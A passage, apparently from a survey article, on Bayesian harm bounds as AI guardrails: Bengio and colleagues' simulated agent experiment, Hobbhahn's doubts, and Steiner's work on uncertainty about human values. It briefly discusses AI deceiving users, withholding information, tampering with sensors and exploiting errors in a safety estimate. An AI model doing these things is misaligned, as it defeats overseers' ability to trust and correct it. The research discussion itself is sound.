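Disagreement between theories can also help detect a problem that distance from the data would not. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself, while another predicts whether a sensor will record harm. As long as the sensor works, the data cannot distinguish the two theories, and for a small enough $\alpha$ the rule is very likely to keep both. If the first theory predicts that tampering with the sensor is harmful, the system can avoid tampering even if it has never observed it.

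#### How well the bound works

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. The 1,024 possible theories were all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005.

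With $\alpha$ close to 0, the agent rarely died but earned little, because the rule rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the agent performed much as it did with the plain average over theories, though it sometimes died more often and earned less. The sceptic's worry about excessive caution was justified in this test, even though the agent could compute its posterior directly and the true theory was among those it considered.

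Computing the posterior for realistic systems is an unsolved problem. A forum post introducing the research of the same title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, grants that obtaining such an oracle is probably the hard part. Bengio is more hopeful in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, because neural estimates of a posterior can approach the exact one as computing power grows, even with limited data. The same resources that make AI more capable might then also make it safer. But more computation would not correct a bad prior, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimate.

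### Doubts about the value for alignment

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on Bayesian machine learning, once hoped Bayesian methods would solve some core problems of alignment. By 2023 he thought probably fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on them. Bayesian deep learning tended to lag years behind the best systems, and its methods often needed too much computation for large models. He also expected advanced AI to be a messy combination of networks, which might not handle uncertainty correctly as a whole even if each part did.

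His most important objection is that uncertainty estimates help when a model lacks information, but the greatest dangers he sees are deception and goals that differ from the intended ones. A model that understands a situation and misleads its users may be justifiably confident in all its predictions. The sceptic in the Guaranteed Safe AI discussion similarly worried less about confused models than about capable ones that withhold information.

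A reply in the forum thread *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* accepts that Bayesian inference wasn't very useful at the time, but attributes this partly to researchers testing it mostly on prediction tasks with plenty of data, where ordinary networks already do well. According to the reply, it should matter more when data are scarce, come from different sources, or have to guide actions. The safe exploration experiments described earlier fit this description. The reply doesn't address Hobbhahn's point about deception. Hobbhahn still saw Bayesian research as a hedge in case scaling up ordinary networks proves insufficient.

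Steiner surveyed uncertainty estimation because he wanted error bars on an AI's model of human values, and found that neither standard kind of uncertainty suited this purpose. Aleatoric uncertainty has to be learned from outcomes, and nobody has correct labels for human values. Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by how much models trained in the same way disagree, so it would be low if the models all learned the same mistaken idea of what people want.

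He also worried that an AI searching for the highest-rated plan may find one whose rating and error bar are both wrong. As with reward models, a guaranteed return to a cautious prior would limit this risk only for plans that the model represents as far from its data.

Steiner concluded that an AI also needs to be uncertain whether its developers chose the right training procedure. He compared alignment to communication, in which people try to convey something through data and design, and the AI should be unsure how to interpret it. He didn't know how to construct this kind of uncertainty. A prior over functions from inputs to ratings doesn't include it, because such a prior rests on the assumption that the ratings in the data mean what the developers intended.
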